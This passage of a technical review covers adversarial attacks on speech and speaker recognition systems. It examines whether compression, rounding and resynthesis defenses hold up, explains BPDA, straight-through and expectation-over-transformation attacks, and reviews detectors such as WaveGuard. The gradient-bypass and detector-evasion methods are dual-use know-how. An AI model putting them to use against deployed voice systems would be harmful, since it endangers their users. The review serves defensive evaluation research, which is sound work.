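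The attack used a genetic algorithm, which needs no gradients. It changes the audio at random and keeps the versions that bring the model closer to the target word. Rajaratnam and colleagues made 1,800 adversarial recordings this way and mixed them with 1,800 benign ones. They reported precision, the share of flagged recordings that were adversarial, which lets us calculate how many benign recordings each method flagged.

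| Method | Attacks caught | Honest recordings flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Band-pass filter | 40.6% | 1.1% |
| MP3 | 70.7% | 4.8% |
| AAC | 81.2% | 4.3% |
| Opus | 81.8% | 4.8% |
| Stereo panning and 1% lengthening | 82.4% | 3.6% |
| Speex | 88.5% | 6.0% |
| At least three of the six agree | 88.1% | 3.6% |
| At least two of the six agree | 91.2% | 6.3% |

Combining methods helped only a little. Requiring three votes caught about as many attacks as Speex did alone, with fewer false alarms. Requiring two caught slightly more attacks, with about the same number of false alarms. Rajaratnam and colleagues also trained classifiers on the model's outputs. The best of these caught 94.4% of attacks but flagged at least 12.5% of benign recordings.

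For comparison, they cite Yang and colleagues, who tried to undo the same kind of attack by rounding samples to multiples of 256 and recovered the right word 63.8% of the time.

Half of the recordings in this test were adversarial, which makes the detectors look more precise than they would be if attacks were rare. If only one recording in a thousand were adversarial, Speex would flag about 67 benign recordings for every attack it detected. Some of those false alarms would do little harm, because a system that asked the user to repeat a flagged word would often be correcting a real mistake. The model had correctly recognized only 40.4% of the benign recordings that the two-vote rule flagged, compared with 92.7% of those the rule let through.

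Rajaratnam and colleagues found that the attacks that got past the two-vote rule had changed the recording's average frequency by 988 Hz, compared with 1,176 Hz for the attacks it caught. They infer that the missed perturbations were lower in frequency, closer to the range of speech, and warn that an attacker could put them there on purpose.

Neural codecs can also detect attacks, but how well they work depends heavily on the codec. Chen, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Codec-based Adversarial Sample Detection for Speaker Verification*, set each detector to flag 0.1% of unattacked recordings. DAC caught about 96% of attacks at its best setting, while EnCodec with two codebooks caught 15%, because it changed the speaker scores of many unattacked recordings as much as those of attacked ones.

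### The cost on ordinary speech

How much compression harms recognition of clean speech depends partly on whether the recognizer was trained on compressed audio. In Andronic and colleagues' tests, very faint brown noise barely affected the recognizer, raising its error rate from 17.8% to 17.9%. Compressing those almost clean recordings to 24 kbps raised the error rate to 25.3%. The recognizer trained on 24 kbps audio had an error rate of 20.2% on clean speech in that format, so by a rough estimate, retraining avoided two-thirds of the increase.

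Whether compression is worthwhile also depends on how common attacks are. By Das and colleagues' figures, MP3 lowers the average word error rate only if more than about 6% of recordings are adversarial, and AMR only if more than about 16% are. For Andronic and colleagues' recognizer trained on uncompressed speech, the threshold for MP3 is about 60%, because MP3 adds more errors to clean speech than it removes from adversarial speech. The average error rate is a poor guide for someone worried about targeted attacks, though, because one forced command to transfer money can do more harm than many misheard words. Preventing that command may justify using compression even when it raises the average error rate.

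Current systems would not necessarily lose the same amount of accuracy from these defenses. DeepSpeech got more than a third of the words wrong in Das and colleagues' test before any attack or compression, while the base version of Whisper got about 5% wrong in Prescott and colleagues' tests on other recordings. The speaker recognition figures also don't measure how much the defenses harm transcripts, because a codec can make a speaker harder to identify and still keep the words clear.

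### What a non-adaptive test can establish

When a defense stops attacks that ignored it, the result applies to attackers who reuse old adversarial files or don't realize that a messaging app will re-encode the audio before it reaches the recognizer. A failure is more informative, because if variable-bitrate MP3 doesn't stop an attacker who hasn't planned for it, there is little reason to expect it to stop one who has.

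Joshi, Villalba and colleagues (2021), in *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, left non-adaptive attacks out of their tests on speaker recognition, arguing that they make defenses look better than they are. Even when the attacker knew about the defense, one of their results depended heavily on whether the attacker could compute its exact gradient. They rebuilt each recording from its mel spectrogram with a neural network called a vocoder, then attacked a system that had to tell 40 speakers apart. With no defense, an iterative attack that changed each sample by at most 0.01 of full scale reduced accuracy to 0%. With the vocoder in place, accuracy was 99.5% when the attacker could only approximate the vocoder's gradient, but 0.8% when the attacker could compute it exactly.

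## How does an attacker get a gradient through a codec?

Joshi and colleagues' vocoder left plenty of recordings that could fool the system. The attacker with only an approximate gradient failed to find them.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found the same problem in seven of the nine image defenses they examined, all accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The seven relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients, meaning that the design of the defense leaves an attacker without a useful gradient. The paper's attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly.

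### Why a failed attack proves little

A gradient attack fails when the gradient is useless, even if adversarial inputs exist nearby. A zero gradient means only that infinitely small changes to the input have no effect, and an attacker can make larger changes.

Athalye and colleagues describe three ways a defense can make the gradient unreliable. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, often because the processing includes a step like rounding or a codebook lookup. Stochastic gradients vary from run to run because the defense is random, as when linear predictive coding uses fresh noise each time. Vanishing or exploding gradients occur when the processing repeats a computation many times, so the gradient shrinks toward zero or becomes extremely large during backpropagation. Griffin–Lim phase estimation also repeats a computation in this way, but Hussain and colleagues still attacked through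 it successfully.

One of the nine defenses, Defense-GAN, resembles resynthesis because it replaces each image with the closest one that a generative network can produce. Athalye and colleagues searched among the network's own outputs and found images that the classifier got wrong. A perfect version of the defense would return those images unchanged and so offer no protection. In practice, the defense finds the closest image only approximately, and its errors disrupted the attack. A second attack, which accounted for these errors, succeeded on 45% of images. Other attacks might succeed on the rest.

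### Running the codec forwards and a stand-in backwards

Let C be the codec, f the recognizer and u = C(x) the processed audio. The chain rule splits the gradient into two factors:

∇x L(f(C(x)), y) = J_C(x)ᵀ · ∇u L(f(u), y)

The factor on the right describes how the loss changes with the processed audio, and an attacker who has the recognizer's weights can compute it. The Jacobian, J_C, is a table of how each output sample of the codec changes with each input sample. For rounding, every entry is zero unless a sample lies exactly on a boundary, so the product is zero.

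Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) replaces only the Jacobian. The attacker chooses a differentiable function g that behaves roughly like C, runs the real codec forwards, and uses g backwards:

∇x L(f(C(x)), y) ≈ J_g(x)ᵀ · ∇u L(f(u), y), with u = C(x)

The simplest choice is the identity, g(x) = x, which is reasonable if the codec's output is close to its input. The Jacobian then disappears from the formula:

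∇x L(f(C(x)), y) ≈ ∇u L(f(u), y), with u = C(x)

With the straight-through estimator, the attacker computes the gradient for the processed recording and applies it to the original one. The idea comes from training networks with on-off units, which have the same zero-slope problem. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (Bengio, Léonard and Courville, 2013) describes it as a heuristic that copies the gradient past the unit. The estimate is biased, but it has the right sign for a single layer of such units.

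It is important to use the real codec in the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in for both passes, the attack was many times less effective against one defense and useless against another. Such an attack optimizes against the stand-in instead of the deployed system. With BPDA, each step is slightly wrong but starts from the defended system's real output, so the attack usually still works but needs more steps.

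A better stand-in can turn a partly successful attack into a fully successful one. One of the nine defenses converts each pixel value into a row of bits, each set by a hard threshold. Its designers' own adaptive attack reduced the classifier's accuracy only to 50%. Athalye and colleagues replaced each threshold with a gradual ramp in the backward pass, and accuracy fell to 0% under the same limit on the perturbation.

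### Why the identity works for rounding

In the earlier example with a step of 256, rounding removed some changes of 100 and enlarged others, but the average change was still about 100. The same holds for any step q and any smaller perturbation d, as long as the samples are spread evenly between rounding boundaries. A share d/q of them change by q, so

E[Q(x + d) − Q(x)] = (d/q) · q = d

The slope is zero for almost every individual sample, but the slope of the average is one, the same as for the identity.

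In that example, the error on a single sample is large, typically about 125, but a recognizer combines many samples. If the errors are independent and each sample matters equally, the errors mostly cancel, leaving an error of about 1% over the 16,000 samples in a second of audio.

The argument fails where samples are not evenly spread. In digital silence, for example, rounding completely removes a perturbation of 100. The identity gradient is wrong there, but it still pushes the perturbation in a consistent direction, and the perturbation starts to have an effect once it passes 128.

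Yang and colleagues avoided the problem by optimizing a perturbation measured in units of the rounding step q. If k is a whole number, then Q(x + qk) = Q(x) + qk, so rounding leaves the perturbation unchanged. The drawback is that the smallest possible change to a sample is a full step.

### JPEG as a precedent

Image researchers had already had the same argument about JPEG, which rounds frequency coefficients much as MP3 does. In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) tested JPEG, bit-depth reduction and three other transformations against attackers who knew the classifier but not the defense. The two strongest defenses rebuilt the image from a random subset of its pixels or from patches of clean images. Guo and colleagues attributed this strength to the defenses' "non-differentiable nature and their inherent randomness". Athalye and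 colleagues soon listed both properties among the causes of obfuscated gradients.

Shin and Song, in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*, showed how to attack through JPEG. All of its steps except rounding were easy to write in differentiable form. For rounding, they substituted

round(x) + (x − round(x))³

This approximation differs from true rounding by at most 0.125. Its slope is zero at whole numbers and rises to 0.75 halfway between them. Unlike the identity, which treats all coefficients alike, it therefore gives the most weight to coefficients that a small change could push over a rounding boundary.

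At quality 25, the heaviest JPEG compression tested, the classifier labeled 60.2% of unattacked images correctly. An attack that could change each color value by at most 1 part in 255 reduced accuracy to 52.0% when it ignored JPEG and to 12.9% when it used a differentiable version of JPEG.

Athalye and colleagues then showed that even this approximation was unnecessary. They bypassed JPEG and bit-depth reduction by treating all of JPEG, and likewise all of bit-depth reduction, as the identity in the backward pass. They also bypassed the other three transformations Guo and colleagues had tested. Against the strongest of the five, they forced the label they chose every time, using the smallest perturbation in the original tests.

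Attackers can also replace only the rounding step's gradient with the identity, as *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) does to make photographs resist use in deepfakes. For JPEG, this gives nearly the same gradient as treating the whole codec as the identity. The encoder transforms the image and divides by the step size, and the decoder reverses both operations, so their gradients cancel, except for a step that reduces color detail. The attack can still favor frequencies that survive compression, because the forward pass uses the real rounding. The same cancellation should hold approximately for MP3.

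### Why a codebook is harder

In a neural codec, the encoder and decoder are complicated networks whose gradients do not simply cancel, and the decoder's output may sound like the input without matching it sample by sample. An attacker who treats the whole codec as the identity when computing gradients therefore discards the real gradients of the encoder and decoder. The attacker can keep them by treating only the quantizer as the identity, as engineers do when they train a codec.

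Prescott and colleagues treated the whole codec as the identity function when computing gradients in their standard adaptive attack. Their stronger attack, SoftVQ-PGD, keeps the encoder and decoder gradients and replaces each codebook lookup with a smooth weighted average of the entries. They did not test treating only the quantizer as the identity, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from each change.

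Even for the quantizer alone, the identity approximates a codebook less well than it approximates rounding. Rounding treats each number separately, so raising one number cannot lower its output or change the others. A codebook lookup compares the whole frame with every entry and returns the nearest. Suppose a codebook contains (0, 0) and (4, 2), and the frame is (2.3, 0.3), which is slightly closer to (0, 0). Adding 0.2 to the first number makes (4, 2) the nearest entry, so the output's second number rises by 2 even though the attacker changed only the first. If that rise helps the recognizer more than the change in the first number hurts it, the step weakens the attack.

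A codebook can also discard some changes. If all its entries had the same second number, a change to the second number of its input would reach the decoder only if a later codebook encoded it. Using the identity means assuming that every change reaches the decoder.

Errors also have less chance to cancel than with rounding, because EnCodec with six codebooks makes only 450 lookups a second, compared with 16,000 rounding operations for 16 kHz audio, and each lookup determines 128 numbers. Codebook entries are also unevenly spaced, because training places them where they best represent the training data.

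The straight-through estimator is accurate enough to train codecs such as EnCodec, but training averages over a huge number of recordings, while an attacker usually optimizes one. *Restructuring Vector Quantization with the Rotation Trick* (2024) reports that even in training, the estimator can produce poor models that leave much of the codebook unused. The paper proposes instead passing the gradient through the rotation and rescaling that would turn the encoder's output into the chosen codebook entry. The gradient then depends on where the output lay relative to that entry, whereas the straight-through estimator gives the same gradient for every frame the entry represents.

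### Averaging over many versions of a transformation

Expectation over transformation (EOT) addresses a different problem, which is that the attacker may not know exactly what processing the input will go through. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced it for images, because adversarial images often stopped working when the camera angle changed. The attacker optimizes the average loss over a distribution T of transformations:

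maximize E[ L(f(t(x + δ)), y) ] over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, with t drawn from T

In EOT, the gradient of the average loss is the average of the gradients for each transformation, so the attacker can estimate it by sampling a few transformations at each step. If those transformations include rounding, the attacker also needs BPDA to get each gradient.

Expectation over transformation (EOT) was first used against processing that really is random. One of the nine image defenses that Athalye and colleagues studied resized and padded each image at random. Its designers dismissed an attack over all the possible choices as "computationally impossible", and their strongest attack left accuracy at 32.8%. Athalye and colleagues used EOT to reduce it to 0%. Das and colleagues gave a similar reason for not testing adaptive attacks on audio compression. Athalye and colleagues reject such arguments because making an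 attack take ten times as long does not make a defense more robust.

An attacker would need EOT against linear predictive coding with random noise if the defender drew new noise for every recording. But Hussain and colleagues used the same noise in the defense and the attack, so their adaptive test doesn't show how much protection fresh noise would add.

An attacker can also use averaging when the codec isn't random but its settings are unknown. Shin and Song optimized images against four versions of the classifier at once, one without JPEG and three with different JPEG quality settings. They used a weighted average that gave more weight to the versions the attack was fooling least. The table shows how often the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label when each color value could change by at most 7 on a scale of 0 to 255.

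| Attack optimized against | No JPEG | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No JPEG | 99.2% | 9.6% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Quality 25 only | 1.3% | 3.3% | 14.2% | 64.5% |
| All four versions | 97.2% | 90.5% | 84.2% | 69.1% |

An attack tuned to a single setting did badly at the others. Optimizing against all four settings removed most of the advantage a defender could gain by keeping the bitrate secret. At quality 25, the resulting attack did slightly better than the one tuned to that setting.

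The remaining use is to smooth a codec that is fixed and known. Prescott and colleagues add random noise η to the audio before the codec and average the loss over different draws:

maximize E[ L(f(C(x + δ + η)), y) ] over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Noise can make the averaging argument exact for rounding. If η is spread evenly between −q/2 and q/2, the average of Q(x + η) is exactly x, even in silence. Noise helps less with a codebook if the attacker still uses the identity in the backward pass. It changes where the attacker computes the gradient, but the gradient still contains no information about how the codec chooses its entries. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) left EOT out of its attacks on learned image codecs because those codecs are deterministic.

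### Signs of a blocked gradient

An adaptive attack should never do worse than a non-adaptive one, because an attacker who knows about the defense can always submit the non-adaptive perturbation. If it does, the optimization has failed. Prescott and colleagues saw this with EnCodec at six codebooks. Whisper's word error rate was 10.5% under a non-adaptive attack limited to 0.001 of full scale, but only 7.1% under the adaptive attack with the identity gradient, even though that attack's limit was five times as high.

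Räber and colleagues found an even clearer case in Hyperprior, a learned image codec. The table compares it with two other learned codecs, HiFiC and ELIC, by the percentage of images that a classifier still labeled correctly when an attacker could change each color value by at most 8 parts in 255. The "trained stand-in" is a separate network that the researchers trained to imitate the codec and used only in the backward pass.

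| Codec | No attack | Attack ignores codec | Codec's own gradient | Identity | Trained stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.7% | 27.2% | 78.7% | 3.2% | 0.0% |
| HiFiC | 61.5% | 56.8% | 6.7% | 32.2% | 8.0% |
| ELIC | 60.0% | 57.6% | 9.0% | 27.2% | 5.0% |

Hyperprior would look like a perfect defense if it were tested only with an attack through its own gradient. When Räber and colleagues replaced that gradient with random numbers, the attack did about equally well, so the gradient had contained nothing useful. The other two codecs' own gradients worked much better than the identity, so a test that used only the identity would have made those codecs look far more robust than they are.

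An attack that uses no gradients should also do worse than one that does, because it has less information. It can estimate how the loss changes by trying different inputs. Changing one sample at a time would take 16,000 runs of the recognizer for each second of audio. Bengio and colleagues describe a method that needs fewer runs because it changes every sample at once by random amounts and compares the results. If this kind of search, or plain random guessing, finds adversarial inputs that the gradient attack missed, the gradient attack failed because its gradient was bad. Athalye and colleagues also treat it as a warning when a single large gradient step beats many small ones.

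Raising the limit on the perturbation is another useful check. Without any limit, an attacker could replace the whole recording, so every defense should fail. When Hussain and colleagues attacked linear predictive coding with the straight-through estimator, their detector still caught every attack at a limit of 16,000, about half of full scale. This defense builds its output from random noise, and the output doesn't match the input sample by sample, so the identity function approximates the defense poorly. With a differentiable version of the transformation, the attack defeated the detector with an average peak perturbation of 2,167.

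The attacker's loss can also show that an attack is stuck. Prescott and colleagues found that the loss changed only modestly under the identity gradient, even with larger perturbations, but much more under SoftVQ-PGD. A flat loss alone could mean either that the gradient is blocked or that the defense works. If another attack changes the loss on the same system under the same limit, that suggests the gradient was blocked.

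A defense can pass all these checks and still seem strong because of a bad gradient. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, criticize researchers for treating the warning signs in the 2018 paper as a conclusive test, when the signs do not cover every case. Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that the list might be incomplete. They recommend running many attacks and scoring each input by the attack that did best on it, which gives a lower and more realistic estimate of robustness than any single attack's average result.

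## Which early defenses fell to adaptive attacks, and at what loudness?

In the 2018 paper that introduced their attack on DeepSpeech, Carlini and Wagner also used the straight-through estimator to produce recordings that DeepSpeech still transcribed as the target phrase after MP3 compression. The perturbation had to be about 15 dB louder than without MP3, or between five and six times the amplitude. Their average without MP3 was −31 dB, so the louder perturbation would be at about −16 dB, or roughly a sixth of the speech peak.

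Carlini and Wagner describe their MP3 attack in a single paragraph, with no bitrate, success rate or number of recordings, so the paper shows that an attacker can get through MP3 but not how reliably. They also made recordings that survived random noise at −30 dB, by averaging over different draws of the noise, and those perturbations had to be about 10 dB louder. Random noise removes nothing from the signal, so much of the extra 15 dB needed for MP3 may simply be what a perturbation needs to tolerate disturbance.

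When the developers of ADAGIO dismissed adaptive attacks as too slow, one that worked against MP3 was already public.

### Rounding, smoothing and downsampling

Yang and colleagues first tested simple transformations on a small model that recognizes ten one-second commands. A genetic algorithm attack that did not account for the defense made the model output the attacker's command 84% of the time. Rounding samples to multiples of 256 cut this to 2.1%, median smoothing to 2.7% and downsampling to 8 kHz to 3.2%. Rounding lowered accuracy on unaltered commands only from 89.2% to 89.0%. They also tested the transformations on 25 songs in which other researchers had hidden spoken commands. The recognizer picked up every hidden command before processing and only one or two afterwards.

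The genetic attack was a weak test of rounding because Yang and colleagues kept its perturbations within 5, far below the rounding step of 256. A change of 5 pushes a sample past a rounding boundary only about 2% of the time.

The adaptive test used a different model, DeepSpeech, and a different attack, Carlini and Wagner's, so the results do not show what an adaptive attacker would have done to the command model. The test covered 50 recordings from each of two datasets, LibriSpeech and Common Voice. The attack succeeded on 98% of the LibriSpeech recordings and 100% of the Common Voice recordings against rounding, 98% and 96% against median smoothing, and 92% and 90% against downsampling. These attacks did not need elaborate methods. Downsampling has an exact gradient, and for median smoothing the attacker can pass the gradient to whichever sample was the median.

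Yang and colleagues found that an attack needed an average perturbation of −9.5 dB to beat rounding on Common Voice, or about a third of the speech peak, compared with −35.7 dB for an attack on the unprotected system. They wrote that people could ignore the extra loudness, but −9.5 dB is louder than the −15 to −45 dB range they describe as tolerable.

Their attack probably made rounding look harder to beat than it is. They built the perturbation from whole rounding steps, so the smallest possible change to a sample was 256. Hussain and colleagues later used the straight-through estimator against rounding with a step of 1,024, and their peak change averaged only 215, less than a single step in either defense.

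### Comparing half a recording with the whole

Yang and colleagues concluded that transformations were a poor defense and proposed a detector instead. It transcribes the first part of a recording, usually half, and compares the result with the same portion of the full transcript. For a benign recording, the two should nearly match. In one example, DeepSpeech transcribed a whole adversarial recording as "this is an adversarial example", but its first half as "thes on adequate".

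The detector had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.93 on LibriSpeech and 0.94 on Common Voice. AUC is the chance that the detector gives a random adversarial recording a higher suspicion score than a random benign one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

Yang and colleagues also tried three adaptive attacks. Altering only the first half of the recording worked 2% of the time, and attacking the halves separately and then joining them failed. The third attack optimized the whole recording and its first half together, which lowered the AUC to 0.61 when the detector also split the recording in half. When the detector instead chose a random split point between 20% and 80% of the way through, its AUC was 0.79 even against an attacker who had prepared for three split points. They therefore described the random version as robust.

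A better attack broke the defense. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) suspected a mistake in the original evaluation because its adaptive attacks often failed even with no limit on loudness, when any working attack should succeed.

Their own attack was similar to the third one Yang and colleagues had tried. It minimized the sum of two losses, one for the full recording and one for its first part. They fixed the goals in advance, so the full recording had to produce the target phrase and the first part had to produce the beginning of that phrase. The two goals can conflict if the attacker instead steers the first part toward whatever the full recording currently produces. To handle random split points, they optimized for splits at 25%, 50% and 75% at the same time.

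This attack produced the target phrase and fooled the detector every time. The median peak change, on a 16-bit scale, rose from 41 without the detector to 46 with it, an increase of only 1 dB. Tramèr and colleagues could not identify what had gone wrong in the earlier attack because its code was not public, but they concluded that small differences in implementation can determine whether an attack works.

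### WaveGuard

WaveGuard, a detector by Hussain and colleagues, compares transcripts of a recording from before and after a transformation. With DeepSpeech as the transcriber, it flagged a recording if the two transcripts differed by more than a set share of their characters, which ranged from 32% to 48% depending on the transformation.

Against targeted attacks that were not designed to evade WaveGuard, all five transformations gave a detection accuracy of at least 95%, and most reached 99% or 100%. This included even an attack that Qin and colleagues had designed to survive playback in a room. The detector was less accurate, at 83% to 92%, against an untargeted attack that added the same perturbation to every recording. That attack garbles the original words instead of replacing them, so the transcripts before and after transformation are harder to tell apart.

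To evade the detector, Hussain and colleagues minimized the sum of two losses, one for each version of the recording. Each loss falls as the target phrase t becomes more likely:

L(f(x + δ), t) + L(f(C(x + δ)), t), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The attack ran for 5,000 iterations on each of 100 recordings. Whenever both transcripts matched the target phrase, it reduced the limit ε by a fifth and kept searching for a quieter perturbation. The table gives peak changes on a 16-bit scale. Half of the test recordings were non-adversarial, so an accuracy of 50% is no better than chance.

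| Transformation | Starting limit | Average peak change | Phrase in original version | Phrase after processing | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 81 | 100% | – | – |
| Filtering | 500 | 92 | 91% | 72% | 50% |
| Rounding to 6 bits | 500 | 215 | 100% | 81% | 50% |
| Downsampling to 6 kHz | 500 | 342 | 100% | 78% | 50% |
| Linear predictive coding | 500 | 500 | 43% | 0% | 86% |
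| Linear predictive coding | 1,000 | 1,000 | 72% | 0% | 72.5% |
| Linear predictive coding | 4,000 | 2,167 | 100% | 73% | 50% |
| Mel-spectrogram inversion | 500 | 500 | 34% | 0% | 95.5% |
| Mel-spectrogram inversion | 1,000 | 1,000 | 53% | 0% | 84% |
| Mel-spectrogram inversion | 4,000 | 2,461 | 100% | 31% | 50% |

Filtering, rounding and downsampling all failed against adaptive attacks at the lowest perturbation limit. Linear predictive coding and mel inversion became useless as detectors only when the perturbation was plainly audible, at about 27 and 30 times the size, respectively, of the one that fooled DeepSpeech without WaveGuard.

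Hussain and colleagues count a detector as broken when its AUC falls to 0.5 or below. By that definition mel inversion broke, although only 31% of the processed recordings produced the exact phrase. The others came close, with an average character error rate of 8%, and the detector does not flag differences that small. A system that used mel inversion to clean its input and acted only on an exact command would still have blocked 69% of these attacks.

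An attacker who only wants to garble transcripts may not need to optimize against WaveGuard. In *Catch Me If You Can*, Wu and Rajan (2021) used no gradients and no knowledge of the recognizer. They found the parts of a recording that louder sounds mask, and either raised them to the edge of audibility or deleted them. WaveGuard detected these recordings less well than those from two earlier attacks. MP3 also discards masked sounds, so if deleting them is enough to change a transcript, compression can cause the same kind of error. A recording that no longer contains them also gives a codec less to remove.

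Researchers still use WaveGuard's transformations for comparison. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) includes rounding, downsampling and linear predictive coding among its baseline defenses for systems that detect synthetic speech.

### Is audio harder to attack than images?

Hussain and colleagues argue that the failure of transformations as a defense for image classifiers does not fully carry over to speech. An image classifier outputs one label, while a speech recognizer outputs a sequence of letters, each of which depends on other parts of the recording. An attacker has to get every letter right in both the original and the transformed recording. The researchers say this is why even simple transformations force the attacker to use a much louder perturbation.

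The evidence for this explanation is weak. Filtering also required two matching transcripts, and it raised the average peak change only from 81 to 92. Tramèr and colleagues had to control a full transcript and the transcripts of three shorter sections, which raised the required loudness by 1 dB. Carlini and Wagner estimated that each extra character in the target phrase adds about 0.1 dB, so a 40-character command would account for only about 4 dB of the 30 dB that mel inversion added. Most of the increase must therefore come from the transformation itself or from the difficulty of optimizing through it.

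The optimization may have been at fault. With the limit at 500, the attack on mel inversion produced the target phrase in only 34% of the unprocessed recordings. Without WaveGuard, the same attack succeeded every time with an average peak change of 81. Perturbations that worked on unprocessed recordings therefore existed well within the limit, but the attack usually missed them when it also had to succeed on the processed version. The two goals may have conflicted, or a poor gradient from the processed version may have outweighed a good one from the unprocessed version.

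Phase estimation may have made the gradient less accurate. The attack computed the gradient through a separate, differentiable version of the Griffin–Lim algorithm, and small errors can build up over the algorithm's many iterations. Any mismatch between that version and the actual defense would add to the error.

Hussain and colleagues did little to tune the attack. They weighted both losses equally because the losses were similar in size, and they did not average the gradient over repeated runs. Better tuning might have strengthened the attack, as better gradients did against linear predictive coding and, in tests by Prescott and colleagues, against neural codecs, so an attack quieter than the reported peak changes of 2,461 and 2,167 may exist.

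Still, the attack on mel inversion improved steadily as the limit rose. The character error rate between the processed transcript and the target phrase was 44% at a limit of 500, 34% at 1,000 and 8% at 4,000. A blocked gradient would not usually allow this. Mel inversion and linear predictive coding may well be harder to attack than rounding, even if the true gap is smaller than the table suggests.

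Hussain and colleagues also tested WaveGuard on perturbations made for the unprotected recognizer and amplified to a peak of 8,000. WaveGuard still detected them almost perfectly, whereas attacks on images often transfer from an unprotected model to a protected one. But amplifying a perturbation does not adapt it to the defense, so this test is weak evidence that WaveGuard would detect attacks designed to evade it.

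### Codecs in speaker recognition

Speaker recognition gives a clearer example of codecs that seem robust because of a bad gradient. Chen and colleagues tested 22 transformations against attackers who ignored them, then against attackers who knew about them. The second set of attacks used the identity in the backward pass for rounding and all the codecs.

Adaptive attacks defeated rounding and the variable-bitrate versions of MP3 and AAC. When the attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation took the codec into account, accuracy was 60 percentage points lower with variable-bitrate MP3 and 70 points lower with AAC than when the attack ignored the codec. The perturbation had to be at most about 4 dB louder.

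Against the constant-bitrate codecs, which included Opus, Speex and AMR, the adaptive attack did no better than the attack that ignored the codec, with each sample's change limited to 0.002 of full scale. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the identity gradient rather than to the codecs. The identity is a poor approximation of these codecs because their output does not line up in time with the input. At 16 kHz, for example, a delay of eight samples is half a cycle of a 1 kHz tone. An attacker using the identity gradient would then push that tone in exactly the wrong direction.

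Even with this poor gradient, the attack succeeded when there was no limit on loudness. The perturbation had to be about 18 dB louder to get through constant-bitrate MP3 and 20 dB louder for AAC. These codecs offered little protection even against projected gradient descent that ignored them, which reduced accuracy to between 0% and 23%, depending on the codec and the number of steps.

An attack that estimates gradients by querying the system avoids the alignment problem. When one such attack used knowledge of the codec, accuracy fell from 76.4% to 23.1% with constant-bitrate AAC and from 71.1% to 54.2% with MP3. Variable-bitrate codecs resisted this attack better, probably because the changing bitrate made the estimates unreliable. The codecs' apparent ranking therefore depended on how the attacker obtained the gradient.

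Random noise had protected better than any codec against attackers who ignored it, but it also failed once the attacker averaged over many draws.

Chen and colleagues then combined transformations with adversarial training, which means training the model on adversarial recordings. With adversarial training alone, a model identifying 251 speakers kept 53.8% accuracy under a 100-step attack. Adding rounding raised this to 64.1%, but adding downsampling lowered it to 44.1%. The best combination, which kept 85.5% accuracy, used a random method that groups similar frames of the model's input features and replaces each group with its average. When the researchers tuned the attack and averaged over 275 random groupings at each step, accuracy fell to 60.6%. Adversarial training alone kept 47.0% under its own best attack, so the method's advantage shrank from 31.7 to 13.6 percentage points.

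Attackers may also be able to work inside a codec's representation. In *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks*, Bhattacharya, Krishnamurthy and Rattani (2026) trained a network to create perturbations between a neural codec's encoder and decoder. The attack reached targeted success rates of up to 99% on audio classifiers, including speaker verification systems, and took less than 7 milliseconds per recording. Because the codec's decoder generates these recordings, the perturbations might survive largely intact if a defender used the same codec to clean the input. The 99% figure is for attacks on the classifiers themselves, so it does not show whether the perturbations would survive that defense.

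### Broken, or only more expensive to attack?

An attacker has broken a defense outright if the perturbation can stay about as quiet as it was without the defense. Against other defenses, the attack still works but has to be louder. The table compares the loudness of attacks on DeepSpeech with and without each defense. The figures from Yang and colleagues are for the Common Voice dataset.

| Defense | Source | Without defense | With defense | Added loudness |
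|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-against-whole detector | Tramèr and colleagues | peak of 41 | peak of 46 | 1 dB |
| Filtering | Hussain and colleagues | −45.3 dB | −44.1 dB | 1 dB |
| Rounding, step of 1,024 | Hussain and colleagues | −45.3 dB | −36.7 dB | 9 dB |
| Rounding, step of 256 | Yang and colleagues | −35.7 dB | −9.5 dB | 26 dB |
| Average smoothing | Yang and colleagues | −35.7 dB | −25.1 dB | 11 dB |
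| Median smoothing | Yang and colleagues | −35.7 dB | −23.4 dB | 12 dB |
| Downsampling to 6 kHz | Hussain and colleagues | −45.3 dB | −32.7 dB | 13 dB |
| Downsampling to 8 kHz | Yang and colleagues | −35.7 dB | −20.9 dB | 15 dB |
| MP3 | Carlini and Wagner | −31 dB | about −16 dB | about 15 dB |
| Linear predictive coding | Hussain and colleagues | −45.3 dB | −16.7 dB | 29 dB |
| Mel-spectrogram inversion | Hussain and colleagues | −45.3 dB | −15.1 dB | 30 dB |

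How much louder an attack must be to beat a defense depends on the attacker's skill as well as on the defense. Rounding appears to add 26 dB in one study and 9 dB in another, even though the second study used coarser rounding. The lower figure is the better guide to security, since a real attacker can choose the better method. Differences between attacks also make the absolute levels hard to compare. MP3 and mel inversion both end up near −15 dB, but the attack on mel inversion started from a much quieter perturbation.

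Forcing an attack to be louder helps only if a person is listening and would react. For example, if an attacker plays a video containing a hidden command near someone else's voice assistant, the owner might hear a loud perturbation and stop the video. Eisenhofer and colleagues designed their defense for this kind of case. Their recognizer filters out sounds that people cannot hear, which completely blocked an attack that hid in those sounds. An adaptive attacker could still succeed, but only with audible changes, and in a study with 355 participants, listeners easily told the altered recordings from normal ones. However, participants in a listening test are paying attention, while someone at home may hear a hiss and assume that the recording is bad because they can't make out the hidden command.

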